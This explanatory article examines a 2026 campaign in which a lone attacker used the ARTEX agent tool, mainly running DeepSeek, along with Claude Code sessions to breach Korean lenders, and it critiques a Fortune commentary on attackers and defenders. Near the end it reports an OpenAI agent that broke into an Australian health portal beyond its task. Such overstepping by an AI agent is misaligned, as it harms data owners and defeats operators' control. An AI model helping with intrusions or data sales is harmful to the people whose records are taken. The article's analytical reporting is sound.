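# The lone attacker who used AI agents against seven Korean lenders, and what the case shows about attackers and defenders

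## What happened to the Korean lenders

Between late September and early October 2026, an intruder broke into seven South Korean financial firms and took personal data on about 68,000 people. The American security company CrowdStrike linked the campaign to one unidentified person, possibly 26 years old, who used AI agents (*Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, 2026).

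Three weeks later, a commentary in Fortune used the case as its main evidence in an argument about who gains from AI. *NSA official turned founder* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 27 October, argues that AI multiplies the expertise of attackers while defenders remain short of skilled people. Jay Kaplan once worked in computer network operations at the US National Security Agency and now runs Synack, a company that sells the work of human security testers, so he has a stake in the conclusion. His facts come from CrowdStrike and press reports, and several of the numbers have changed since.

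A language model, such as DeepSeek or Claude, is an AI system that produces text or code in response to text. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it carry out a task over many steps. Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of the science university KAIST, gives an example in *AI is knocking on banks' doors*. A chatbot asked about flights to the island of Jeju returns a timetable, while an agent asked to book one can check the calendar, compare the options and make the reservation. The software that gives the model its tools and instructions is called an agent tool, and the same agent tool can run different models.

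### The first week

KB Kookmin Bank found signs of a possible leak on Wednesday 30 September, shut down the affected server and blocked the route the intruder had used, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI hackers target Korea's banks, trigger industrywide security review*. Shinhan Bank was the first to go public, disclosing on Thursday 1 October that somebody had got into a service that only loan brokers use and reached data on more than 25,000 customers. On Friday KB Kookmin announced a leak affecting 119 people and Hana Bank one affecting 89, while the group that owns Busan Bank reported 11 cases. Woori and NH NongHyup, the other two of the country's five largest banks, saw attempts but found no leak.

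The Financial Services Commission (FSC), South Korea's financial regulator, held an emergency meeting that Friday afternoon with the Financial Supervisory Service, which inspects financial firms, and the Financial Security Institute (FSI), which handles cybersecurity for the sector. The FSC told firms to identify every system that outsiders could easily reach, to look for any path to internal information that did not require a login, and to share the network addresses the attacks came from.

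By Sunday the list of affected lenders had grown to seven. *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*, in The Korea Times, named four banks (Shinhan, KB Kookmin, Hana and Busan), two savings banks (Yegaram and Welcome) and the credit company Hyundai Capital. By then the FSI had found that the hacker who entered Shinhan had used AI and had also disrupted systems at six other institutions, according to the Korea Times editorial *Korea's AI blind spot* (2026).

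Investigators had also found traces of ARTEX on a server they believed the attacker had used. ARTEX is an agent tool for penetration testing, which is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. A Chinese security engineer published it as open-source software in 2026. According to CNA's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks*, it contains no language model of its own and works only once the user connects it to an outside one such as DeepSeek, ChatGPT or Claude. Its developer describes it as a tool for learning and local testing and warns against using it on live systems. But attackers look for the same weaknesses as penetration testers, and differ mainly in lacking the owner's permission. Since anyone can download ARTEX, its Chinese origin does not establish where the attack came from.

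President Lee Jae Myung ordered a thorough investigation on Sunday 4 October, and the financial authorities met the sector's chief executives the same day. On Tuesday the president told the cabinet that AI could now make hacking "easy for even those without special skills", according to Mint's *South Korea bank hacks*, which also reported that police had opened an investigation. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers suspected of using AI agents for cyberattacks on South Korean banks* reported that the National Office of Investigation, the detective arm of the national police, had taken up the Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana cases. Regulators also issued a consumer alert on Tuesday and began a month of special measures against fraud. They suspected that the attackers had scanned a broad range of companies for weaknesses instead of pursuing a single target, and noted that the attacks fell during October's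 long holiday. CrowdStrike published its findings on Wednesday.

The table gives the latest public figures for the seven firms. The larger figures come from *Hacks spread from banks to brokerage, asset manager and crypto exchange*, published by Korea JoongAng Daily in late October.

| Firm | People affected | System entered | Data taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yegaram Savings Bank | 43,246 | not known | not known |
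| Shinhan Bank | 25,729 (at first "about 25,000") | web service for loan brokers | names, phone numbers, annual incomes, loan limits |
| KB Kookmin Bank | 2,210 (at first 119) | mobile work system for employees | names, phone numbers, addresses, encrypted national identity numbers |
| Hana Bank | 89 | sales support system | names, national identity numbers, home and email addresses, phone numbers, workplaces |
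| Busan Bank | 11 | not known | personal details, reportedly of outside developers |
| Welcome Savings Bank | no separate figure | not known | not known |
| Hyundai Capital | no separate figure | not known | not known |

Yegaram and Shinhan account for nearly 97 per cent of the people in the published figures, so "seven lenders" describes the campaign's reach much better than its damage. The familiar total of 68,000, given in Kaplan's commentary, is out of date. The five published figures add up to 71,285, and that leaves out Welcome and Hyundai Capital. First announcements in a breach are best read as minimums. KB Kookmin's figure changed the most, from 119 people (99 customers and 20 current or former employees) to more than eighteen times that number after a later recheck.

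### What the intruder reached, and what stayed closed

*AI hacking spree exposes cracks in financial sector security*, a Korea JoongAng Daily editorial from the first days of the crisis, reported that the intruder got in through supporting systems, namely a portal for loan brokers, an app for employees and a tool for sales staff, but did not reach the core banking networks. Those networks hold accounts and process deposits, loans and transfers, and South Korea's network separation rule requires financial firms to keep such internal networks apart from the internet. Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, likewise reported that several of the firms lost data through systems for employees or loan brokers, not through their core platforms.

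Such a system is worth entering because it can be reached from outside the bank and holds, or can fetch, some of the customer's details. Loan brokers work outside the bank and need this access to follow their customers' applications. Shinhan's system was a mobile website where brokers looked up the status of applications. Securing a bank's core systems does not protect data that the bank has deliberately made available outside them. Large budgets were not enough either, even though Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana had together spent nearly 124 billion won ($92 million) on information security in the previous year.

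So network separation seems to have worked as intended, but it protects against less than many people had assumed. The rule also makes it harder for firms to use AI services that run over the internet, including those meant for defence. The Financial Services Commission plans to ease the rule and have a new group of AI and security specialists judge how well prepared firms are. By November the regulator was assigning a task force to work on lifting the rule altogether.

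The stolen data is roughly what a loan application contains. An official of the Financial Supervisory Service told Jun (2026), in *Gov't issues consumer alert, launches monthlong effort to prevent fraud*, that no passwords had leaked, and as of 6 October the authorities had confirmed no theft from customers' accounts. They feared that criminals would use the data for voice phishing, which is fraud by telephone, or smishing, its equivalent by text message. Both work only if the victim believes the criminal. Hwang Sung-ho, who runs the Korean business of the software company Nord Security, told The Korea Times that a phone number has limited value by itself, but that a criminal who can connect it to someone's income or possible loan limit can create a convincing, personal scam. The official expected swindlers to pose as loan advisers or to offer victims compensation for the breach. Regulators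 therefore warned people not to trust a caller just because the caller knew their income.

### From seven firms to thirty-seven

On 14 October the FSC raised its count to 16 firms and about 100,000 records when it released the results of a security check of 555 companies. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) lists the nine additions: two more savings banks, another credit company, two online investment firms, a provider of electronic financial services, two cryptocurrency businesses and the federation of community credit cooperatives.

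Brokerages and insurers followed in the last week of October. Daishin Securities had noticed abnormal access to a server on 17 October. With the FSI's help, it spent ten days checking more than 60,000 signals that looked like normal traffic before confirming that the intruder had taken data on 38,490 customers. The cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb and two Mirae Asset group companies, an insurer and an asset manager, reported intrusions within days of each other. By 28 October, 20 firms had been publicly identified, according to *Bithumb, Mirae Asset, Daishin join growing list of cyberattack victims* (Jun, 2026). The first reported loss of money came the next day. Pravang, a small cryptocurrency exchange, lost 100 million won (about $75,000), according to The Korea Times' *Fines won't fix problem* (2026).

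The FSC's next count, on 5 November, was far higher. It listed 40 incidents at 37 firms between 30 September and 3 November, with about 473,000 records leaked and about 1 billion won ($745,000) stolen. Segye Ilbo's *금융당국 "정보 유출 총 37개사에서 47만3000건…자금 탈취 10억원 발생"* breaks the firms down by sector. Since mid-October, the number of banks had stayed at four and credit companies at two, while electronic finance firms had gone from one to ten, investment firms from none to five, insurers from none to three and online lending platforms from two to four. The attacks had moved on from the big banks to smaller firms. It is less clear where the additional records came from. If each customer counts as one record, Daishin's customers explain only about a tenth of the rise from 100,000 to 473,000.

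Reports of that announcement differ on what the records contained. The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026), an English text from the Yonhap news agency, cited the FSC as saying that they did not include names, national identity numbers or bank account numbers. The Korean broadcaster SBS, in *37개 금융사 정보유출 47.3만 건…10억 원 자금 탈취도*, reported that they did include employees' details and customers' names, identity numbers and account numbers, but that the FSC had found no leak of account passwords or similar data that would allow fraudulent payments. Segye Ilbo agrees with SBS. The Korean reports are almost certainly right, because Hana had disclosed the loss of identity numbers a month earlier and Daishin the loss of encrypted account numbers. The English text probably merged two separate statements.

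Yonhap reported in English that the money was stolen from smaller brokerages, insurers and online financial businesses, but SBS reported that it came mainly from small cryptocurrency exchanges, electronic finance firms and online lending platforms. The thieves took pooled funds that the companies managed, such as reward points, deposits awaiting investment and cryptocurrency in internet-connected wallets. The FSC had not yet found any individual customer who had lost money.

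Nobody has publicly tied these later incidents to the person CrowdStrike described. In mid-October regulators were still investigating whether one group had attacked all 16 firms. Police opened a separate preliminary inquiry into the brokerage and cryptocurrency breaches at the end of the month. Around the same time, the authorities traced some 4.4 million probes of financial systems to North Korean internet addresses, which they thought an outsider had most likely hijacked. It is also not clear how many of the intrusions involved AI. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* notes that the FSC's count of 40 includes every incident that firms reported, not just established AI attacks. An argument about what one person can do with AI agents can therefore draw on the seven lenders and the roughly 70,000 people affected, but not on the totals of 37 firms and 473,000 records, which cover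 the whole sector over a month and may involve many attackers.

### The breaches of November

On 9 November somebody broke into the FSI, which had been helping the other victims investigate. The Korea Times' *Financial Security Institute reports data leak following hacking attack* (2026) located the breach in a website that the institute uses to assess the security of financial firms, and quoted officials as saying that information about the firms' security status might have leaked. That would be worse than another leaked customer list, because it could show a later intruder where the firms are vulnerable. HeadTopics' *韓国金融保安院がハッキング被害、個人情報650件流出*, in Japanese, relayed a milder announcement from the institute, that 650 items of personal data, mostly from consent forms, had leaked from a system through which firms submit administrative documents. Neither account establishes whether any security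 assessments leaked.

The largest single leak at a savings bank came two weeks later. Between the night of 22 November and the morning of 25 November, attackers took data on 86,611 customers of Korea Investment Savings Bank in two separate intrusions, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Güney Kore'de bankaya siber saldırı*. That is more people than the published figures for the original seven lenders combined. Samsung Securities then lost files on more than 8,000 customers, again through a supporting system, a website for complaints and inquiries. Cybernews' *Samsung Securities hit by data leak affecting customers* reported that customers had attached the files to their messages, and that the files included account numbers and driver's licence numbers.

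Asia Today's *South Korea moves to prevent financial fraud after cyberattacks* reported that the presidential National Security Office called in the financial regulators on 26 November, and that they agreed to activate services that block strangers from opening accounts or moving money in a victim's name. On about 27 November, malicious code on the Korea Exchange's disclosure website exposed the names and office telephone numbers of 138 people.

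The FSC's total stops at 3 November, so it includes none of this. A later tally by the Citizens' Coalition for Economic Justice, a civic group in Seoul, is much lower, at 110,000 people across 19 institutions, according to The Korea Times' *KRX disclosure platform infected with malicious code, leaks info of 138 people* (2026). The FSC counted records rather than people and covered about twice as many firms.

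## Who carried out the attacks and what the AI did

Almost everything known about the attacker comes from files that the attacker left open on the internet. CrowdStrike's investigation, published on 7 October, began with a single internet address that linked all the attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The server at that address was running ARTEX and had a folder that anyone could open. The folder contained a file of instructions in Chinese for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on how to conduct penetration testing. The file also mentioned a second server, in Hong Kong, which had open folders too.

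According to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*, the researchers found histories of Claude Code sessions, configuration files for ARTEX, and memory files, which hold notes the agent tool can reuse in later sessions. They concluded that the Hong Kong server was the attacker's main base and that the ARTEX server probably carried out the attacks. They also identified nine proxies, machines that relay traffic to hide its origin from the victim.

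After most break-ins, investigators have to work backwards from traces in the victim's systems. A session history is more direct evidence because it records the attacker's own requests in order, though those requests may include false statements. Researchers can check what the attacker typed about a bank against the bank's records, but they have no similar way to check what the attacker typed about themselves.

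### What CrowdStrike concluded, and how firmly

The firmest conclusion is that the servers belonged to whoever attacked the banks. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) reports that the security news site BleepingComputer linked the servers to the attacks with high confidence because the targets in the records overlapped with the banks already in the news.

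CrowdStrike was less sure who the attacker was, judging with "moderate confidence" that the attacker is likely a Chinese speaker and wants money. Intelligence analysts generally use that phrase for a plausible judgement backed by credible information, but not enough to rule out other explanations. The company cited the Chinese-developed tool and the Chinese-language prompts as its grounds, according to *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal.

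The tool is weak evidence of the attacker's origin. Park Sang-won, the head of the FSI, cautioned about this in Realtid's *AI-attacker mot finansbolag och banker*, as did Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, in The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*. The Chinese prompts are stronger evidence, because people normally write to a language model in a language they read well, and a foreigner posing as Chinese would have had to do so even in files that they presumably did not expect anybody to see. But people also copy prompts from one another, and someone who writes in Chinese could be in any country.

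The sessions contain some evidence of a financial motive. The attacker asked where criminals usually sell stolen Korean data and wanted help finding groups that trade in it on Telegram, a messaging service. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, however, the records contain no specific plan for making money. The attacker may have taken the data first and looked for a buyer afterwards. The attacker also asked for a security researcher's résumé that presented the campaign's results, so they may have wanted recognition or a job at least as much as money.

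CrowdStrike did not attribute the campaign to any named group. The Telegram username from the résumé session also appeared in research into weaknesses in a marketplace for digital gifts, and in activity against what may be a Chinese payment platform. The latter is some evidence against a Chinese state operation, since a hacker working for Beijing would have little reason to attack a Chinese payment company. Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for the Chinese foreign ministry, said on 8 October that the ministry was not familiar with the case and that China consistently opposes hacking.

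### ARTEX and its developer

An ordinary vulnerability scanner lists possible weaknesses, and a person must work out which are real and how to use them. ARTEX does that work too, using agents that analyse a target, plan a way in and run the security tools the plan requires. According to Clubic's *Il utilisait l'IA pour pirater des banques*, the software can look for weaknesses, check whether they are exploitable and connect one operation to the next without consulting the user at every step. 정 (2026) explains in *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구* that the user can also change much of the software, including the language model, the agents' roles, the tools and the order of work.

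Realtid, relying on the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, dates the tool's publication to 26 July. On 3 September it won a competition run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, ahead of about 150 teams. Its last public version came out on 24 September, three days before the attack on KB Kookmin Bank began. Whoever attacked the banks could download this prize-winning attack system for free, so they did not have to build one or buy one from criminals.

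The warning against using ARTEX on live systems appeared on its page on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to 정, The Wall Street Journal reported that the developer added an explicit ban on break-ins and data theft only after news of the bank hacks. An earlier ban would probably have made little difference, since terms of use do not stop somebody who is willing to break the law.

On 8 October the developer announced that ARTEX would become closed source, with no more public versions and no support, "given the misuse of the tool". The statement, quoted in The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026), did not mention the South Korean banks. The developer said the project was meant to help organisations test and improve their security. The developer also opposed any illegal use and disclaimed responsibility for it. The project's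 GitHub page disappeared. According to SBS's *한국 금융권 해킹에 등장한 '아르텍스' 결국 공개 중단*, a Chinese technology expert told the news agency AFP that people who had already downloaded the tool could keep using it.

In principle, the companies that supply the models have more control than the developer of ARTEX, because every copy still needs a language model and a supplier can refuse requests or close an account. The attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, which can make it harder for the supplier to know its customer. Attackers can also use other models without a supplier. Lim notes that some Chinese models have relatively weak safeguards and that anyone can download and modify them.

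### Whether the attacker used Claude

Headlines such as The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* featured Anthropic's product prominently. "Claude" can refer to the language model or to the agent tool Claude Code, which can also run on other companies' models. The attacker certainly used Claude Code, but it is much less clear that a Claude model did any of the work.

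According to CrowdStrike, ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The attacker ran additional Claude Code sessions with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Grok 4.6, from Elon Musk's company xAI, so at least some Claude Code sessions did not use Claude. Bot Mutiny points out that BleepingComputer's report does not identify the model used in the other Claude Code sessions.

| Task | Agent tool | Language model |
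|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses and breaking in | ARTEX | mainly DeepSeek |
| Following the penetration-testing instructions | Claude Code | not public |
| Additional sessions, purpose not public | Claude Code | GLM and Grok |
| Asking where to sell stolen Korean data | probably Claude Code | "Claude" in press reports, version not given |
| Drafting the résumé | Claude Code | "Claude" in press reports, version not given |

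Press reports say that the attacker "asked Claude" about selling the data and about the résumé. CrowdStrike's researchers may have known from the files that a Claude model answered, but someone reading a Claude Code history could easily write "Claude" whichever model was running. It is also a little odd that the published accounts give exact versions for DeepSeek, GLM and Grok but none for Claude. These accounts describe only what the attacker requested, and nobody has made public whether the model found any buyers or refused to look.

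The headlines are therefore right about the agent tool, but their claim about the model is unproven. Infosecurity Magazine says the attacker primarily used ARTEX to discover weaknesses and break into services, and no published account reports that a Claude model was used for those break-ins. The file of penetration-testing instructions leaves open the possibility that Claude Code helped with them, whichever model it was running.

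Who could have stopped the attacker depends partly on whose model Claude Code was using. Anthropic can train its own models to refuse a request and monitor their users for abuse. When Claude Code sends the work to GLM or Grok, it is up to Zhipu AI or xAI to make the model refuse. Anthropic did not respond to Reuters' request for comment and does not seem to have made a public statement since.

### One person, aged 26

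The age comes from the résumé request. The user gave an age of 26, but had first entered a birth date that would make the person 19, according to The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*. A 19-year-old looking for work as a researcher would have an obvious reason to add a few years, but that is a guess, and the details could just as well be invented or somebody else's.

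CrowdStrike thought the details probably belonged to the attacker, but it cautioned that the available information could not definitively identify the person, as The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026) reported. Reuters' coverage was less cautious by the next day, changing from saying the suspect "may be" a 26-year-old in China to saying this was "likely".

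Reuters called a phone number from CrowdStrike's report, and the man who answered said he knew nothing about the matter. He also said that someone had stolen his identity, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI tool linked to Korean bank hacks halts public updates*. His denial is weak evidence, since a guilty man might well say the same. But someone who steals personal data has access to many other people's identities, and nothing published so far rules out that the attacker used this man's.

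The evidence that there was only one attacker is somewhat better. The attacks trace back to one pair of servers, and one Telegram username recurs across several unrelated projects. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on adversaries, told reporters that AI "allows one human to target many customers in a very short period of time". All of this is consistent with a single operator, but also with a few people sharing the servers, including one who wanted a résumé.

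On 8 October, South Korean police said they were considering both an individual and an organised group. The next day the Korean security company Logpresso said it had found evidence that CrowdStrike's suspect had been active in a Chinese group that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Korea JoongAng Daily's account of the finding does not link the group to the bank thefts, and a member of such a group could still have carried them out alone. But if Logpresso is right, the attacker had criminal contacts and some experience before ARTEX existed, so the case may not show what AI adds to a beginner's abilities. If the attacker borrowed the suspect's identity, though, Logpresso may have been investigating the wrong person.

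Like the attacker's age, their location is uncertain. The résumé details place the person in southern China, and the Chinese-language prompts are consistent with that. The internet addresses are almost no help in locating the attacker. Police had identified 28 of them by 8 October and found that most served to hide the attacker's real traces. In an earlier count by 정, the traffic passed through more than 20 addresses in about ten countries, including the United States, Japan and Germany. Police warned that an address cannot by itself establish where an attacker is. The same applies to the server in Hong Kong, because people can rent servers there from almost anywhere.

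### Seven lenders and one attacker

The claim that one person attacked seven lenders combines findings from different sources. Korean authorities and the firms themselves reported the number of lenders. CrowdStrike reported that the attacker acted alone, but said the total number of victims was unconfirmed. *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks*, a Yonhap news agency report in The Korea Times, also treated the attacker's identity, the extent of the breaches and the amount of stolen data as open questions.

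Other counts appeared in the same week. The Korea Times reported that the police inquiry centred on "at least five lenders". Reuters reported at least nine banks, but it included those that local media had named as targets, whether or not they had lost data. Realtid also counted nine, by adding two peer-to-peer lending companies to the seven lenders. Seven is a reasonable figure for the first wave, but it did not come from CrowdStrike.

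Press summaries of CrowdStrike's report describe only two of the break-ins in any detail, and these match the ones at Shinhan and KB Kookmin. Attributing the attacks on all seven lenders to one person requires assuming that the same servers attacked the other five firms and that one person controlled the servers throughout.

The first assumption is well supported. The FSI had linked Shinhan's intruder to the six other institutions before CrowdStrike published anything. Several of the intrusions involved the same internet addresses, and Realtid dates the leaks at six of the seven lenders to 27–30 September. Shared addresses are not conclusive on their own, because unrelated customers of a proxy service can appear under the same one. But together with the timing and the traces of ARTEX, they make a single campaign by far the most likely explanation.

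Only the session histories support the second assumption, and the police did not treat it as settled. Jay Kaplan's argument in Fortune depends on it more than on the first. His argument would be nearly as strong if one skilled person had used AI agents to rob three banks in a week instead of seven, but much weaker if a team of five had done it.

### How much the AI did by itself

Early in the crisis, officials did not know whether the attacker had used AI. Lee Eog-won, who chairs the Financial Services Commission, told an emergency meeting that the authorities could not rule it out. By 6 October the president was speaking of signs of AI in some of the incidents. Two days later, after CrowdStrike's report, Lee Eog-won told parliament that the country had no choice but to use AI against attacks that use AI. He also admitted that the official response had been inadequate "even in some very basic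 areas".

The files on the servers make the attacker's use of AI about as certain as anything in the case, but it is less clear how much of the work the AI did. An attacker can use ARTEX much like an advanced scanner, choosing each target, reading the results and approving every move, or can give it a list of banks and come back later for the data. Both uses would leave similar configuration files, and newspapers would describe both as an attack with AI agents.

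An FSI official told the South Korean newspaper Herald Business that an attacker had used ARTEX to hack the financial institutions. In that account a person chose to attack, but it is unclear how closely the person supervised the tool. Clubic reports that the files CrowdStrike analysed reflect sustained activity against several institutions, but are not enough to determine what share of the intrusions ran autonomously. ARTEX's design does not settle the question either, because a user can watch every step even if the software can work without asking at each one.

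A person set up two servers and a chain of proxies, connected ARTEX to a model and looked for buyers. The open folders suggest that this person was careless or in a hurry. It is not known who made the decisions in between, such as which banks to try, which weakness to pursue and when to stop taking data.

Lim said it was highly likely that AI had been involved, because human hackers would need weeks or even months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale. The speed is evidence of automation, but it is weaker evidence of autonomy, because a person can make all the important decisions and still move quickly if software does the searching. Nobody knows how long the attacker prepared, either. ARTEX had been public for about nine weeks before the first known intrusion, which is enough time for at least the lower end of Lim's estimate.

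Reuters reported that insurers were reviewing whether an autonomous AI system fits their policies' definition of a cyber attacker, and who is liable when its actions cause a loss. The South Korean case is probably easier for them than some others, because a person stood to gain from the theft no matter how many of the steps the software carried out.

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies. It estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at only a few important decisions, according to 아시아경제's *AI가 직접 해킹?*. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said that the hackers did little more than tell Claude to continue and question the occasional odd result. Anthropic was in a good position to judge because the hackers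 had used its own model. In the later South Korean case, most of the work probably went through DeepSeek and a reseller, and neither has published an account of it. Anthropic's percentage should not be applied to that case, because the attacker, agent tool and model were all different.

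## The argument that AI multiplies attackers while defenders lack talent

Someone reading about the South Korean hacks could easily conclude that skilled people now matter less in computer security, since software did so much of the work. Jay Kaplan concludes the opposite. His Fortune commentary of 27 October, *AI multiplies attackers’ expertise while defenders are still short on talent* (Kaplan, 2026), can be put in its strongest form as four premises and a conclusion:

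1. One person with AI agents can now break into many institutions within weeks, which once took a skilled team.
2. A person still chooses the targets and decides what the attack is for.
3. AI is weakest at the creative judgement that decides whether an operation succeeds.
4. Few people can look through a thousand machine-generated findings and tell which one is a real way in.
5. So AI makes expert defenders more valuable, and firms should use it to extend their experts' reach instead of cutting staff.

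The conclusion relies on a familiar economic idea that when one part of a job becomes cheaper, the other things the job needs become more valuable if they stay scarce. Kaplan had already made the point in Synack's *Autonomy Was Never the Goal* (2026), four weeks before KB Kookmin Bank noticed its leak. He wrote that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to know which of ten thousand findings matters. AI has made attacks much easier to attempt without making it any easier to know which findings are real.

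Kaplan's evidence in Fortune is mainly a benchmark in which the best AI system did about twice as well once researchers gave it hints. The September article makes a more interesting argument, based on a study by Stanford and Carnegie Mellon researchers. The study set six AI agents and ten professional testers to work on a live network of about 8,000 machines, and the best agent beat nine of the ten people. But only one or two participants typically found a given vulnerability, because people with different backgrounds tried different routes, so good coverage came from combining everyone's findings. Kaplan argues that a model run a thousand times is still one participant and will keep missing the same things. Defenders may be able to get some of that variety from machines, however. In *Lidské patchování je mrtvé. Kdo v éře AI zaváhá, bude zahlcen*, a Czech interview in Computertrends, John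 Hultquist of Google says that different models find different vulnerabilities.

### What Kaplan draws from the NSA

Kaplan told Stanford students in *Crowdsourcing Cybersecurity* (Kaplan, 2016) that he joined the National Security Agency in 2009 and left in early 2013. He worked on counterterrorism, targeting the communications of foreign groups. Synack's biography lists his last post as senior cyber vulnerability analyst and says he spent nearly a decade in cybersecurity at the Defense Department and the NSA, while George Washington University's *SEAS alumnus* lists three years at the NSA itself. Fortune's headline calls him an "official", which slightly overstates his role, but his experience is relevant.

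He writes that the agency had extraordinary tools, but only an operator could decide what was worth going after, recognise which opening justified the risk or improvise when a target behaved unexpectedly. The best operators rarely had the best tools, but they saw a path that nobody else had thought to look for.

This is first-hand testimony about the tools of 2009 to 2013, which did no planning, whereas ARTEX plans a way in. It also compares colleagues who all had excellent tools, so skill would explain most of the difference in their results, however much the tools contributed. Finding out how better tools affect weak operators would require comparing weak operators with and without them.

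The targets were different too. An intelligence agency usually has to get into one particular network, however well it is defended. Thieves need less judgement because they can try dozens of lenders and take data from whichever ones they can get into. South Korean regulators suspected that the attackers had done roughly that.

Kaplan has also drawn a different lesson from the same years in government. In *The Future of Cyber Defense* (Kaplan, 2025), he wrote that the side with better intelligence and more speed wins. Both lessons may be true, but machines' clearest advantage over people is speed.

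### Kaplan's commercial interest

Kaplan co-founded Synack in 2013 and still runs it. The company sells penetration testing by an AI agent called Sara and by more than 1,500 outside researchers. On 5 October 2026, two days before CrowdStrike published its findings, Synack completed a merger with NetSPI, which has over 350 testers, according to Synack's merger page (2026). The investment firm KKR backs the combined company, which has revenue of well over $200 million a year, according to Synack's September 2026 announcement. Axios (2026) reported the deal as part of a surge of mergers and venture investment in security testing as AI increases the risks.

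The commentary states this openly, calling its argument the bet behind the merger. If AI could replace expert testers, the two companies would have spent heavily to combine two workforces that were about to lose their value. Kaplan said almost exactly that in September. Even the NSA passage has some commercial value. He told the Stanford students that having worked there "gives you a lot of credibility" with customers nervous about hiring hackers. In Fortune's *For crowdsourced security startup a carrot and a hack* (2014), a computer science professor called former NSA staff "very marketable".

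None of this makes the argument wrong. Kaplan may have built the company because he believed it, and someone who has watched thousands of tests probably knows better than most commentators where machines fail. Vendors of fully autonomous testing have the opposite interest, so dismissing everyone with something to sell would leave few practitioners to listen to.

Kaplan's interest does affect how much weight his choice of evidence should get. He held the same view before the Korean attacks, so they did not lead him to it, and he had an incentive to pick the details that fit. In September he challenged any fully autonomous platform to compete with his experts and their AI on a real target. Such a contest, with an independent referee, would be much better evidence than the Korean case.

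### Whether AI multiplied expertise or replaced it

The commentary's claim that AI multiplies attackers' expertise is hard to reconcile with its description of the Korean case. According to the commentary, the attacker's own contribution "looks thin" and consisted of choosing the lenders, aiming the agents at them and asking where to sell the data.

Suppose an expert has ten units of skill and a beginner has one. If AI multiplies skill by five, the expert achieves fifty and the beginner five, so the gap between them grows from nine to forty-five. If AI instead adds forty units to anyone's work, the expert still achieves fifty, but the beginner achieves forty-one and nearly catches up. The expert's result is the same in both cases, so only the beginner's can show whether AI multiplies skill or adds a fixed amount.

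If the Korean attacker was close to a beginner, then breaking into seven lenders looks like the second case, in which AI replaces expertise. Replacement increases the number of people who can attack a bank, while multiplication makes a few elite groups more dangerous. Hultquist expects something like replacement, saying that the weakest hackers will become much better, or perhaps already have.

Kaplan has said much the same. In a 2026 TechFinitive interview, *Stop buying tools and start buying coverage*, he said that what once took a skilled adversary "now runs at the cost of compute". In the September article, he wrote that AI had not made attackers smarter and that they needed cheaper attempts instead.

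Kaplan's headline fits a skilled attacker, but his description of the case fits an unskilled one. He could resolve the conflict by keeping the word "multiplies" and dropping "thin". CrowdStrike did not call the attacker unskilled. Its report, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026), described AI tools used "alongside traditional offensive capabilities", which suggests the attacker had some skill. Nobody has established how the work was divided between person and software, so "thin" is Kaplan's inference.

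The commentary obscures this by conflating two cases. Kaplan says that CrowdStrike found no sign of a state programme in Korea, then immediately introduces the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 as "not the first example of state-backed groups" relying on AI. A state-backed group presumably has experts, so AI may well have multiplied its members' existing skills. We can learn little from that campaign about what AI does for someone without such training.

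It would be strange to use "expertise" to mean "intent", though Kaplan comes close when he writes that the software did the legwork and the operator supplied the intent. That meaning would make sense of the first half of the argument, since one person who wants to rob a bank can now rob seven. But in 2016 Kaplan himself listed expertise and motivation separately among the things an intruder needs. The economist David Autor's account, summarised by the Kenan Institute, also requires expertise to be scarce and to serve a goal with market value. Intent is not scarce, since plenty of people would like a bank's customer data, and until recently most of them had no idea how to get it.

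The new reading also weakens the second half. If intent plus software was enough to get into seven lenders, then the operation's success did not depend on creative judgement. Kaplan could reply that it succeeded only partly, since the attacker reached supporting systems but not the core banking networks, and that a more inventive person might have got further. That is possible, but Kaplan would then be conceding that an attacker without much creativity can still take data on some 70,000 people.

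If AI lets an attacker turn intent into results without expertise, it should do the same for a bank trying to keep intruders out, unless attack and defence differ in some relevant way. Kaplan gives one such difference in the September article, where the attacker needs a single path and the defender has to worry about all of them. So a version of the argument survives, in which AI lets more people attack, attempts and findings pile up, and defenders need experts to sort them. This version depends on AI remaining poor at the sorting, but not on AI having multiplied anyone's expertise.

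### Choosing targets and finding the way in

A person almost certainly decided to target South Korean finance, although it is unclear who or what picked the individual banks. Kaplan generalises from this case and the 2025 campaign that people choose the targets. An incident in Australia is a counterexample. In June an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for health statistics. The prime minister disclosed this in September, a month before the commentary appeared. OpenAI said its models had been trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend", according to Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files*. Somebody had given the models a task, but apparently nobody had told them to break into the portal.

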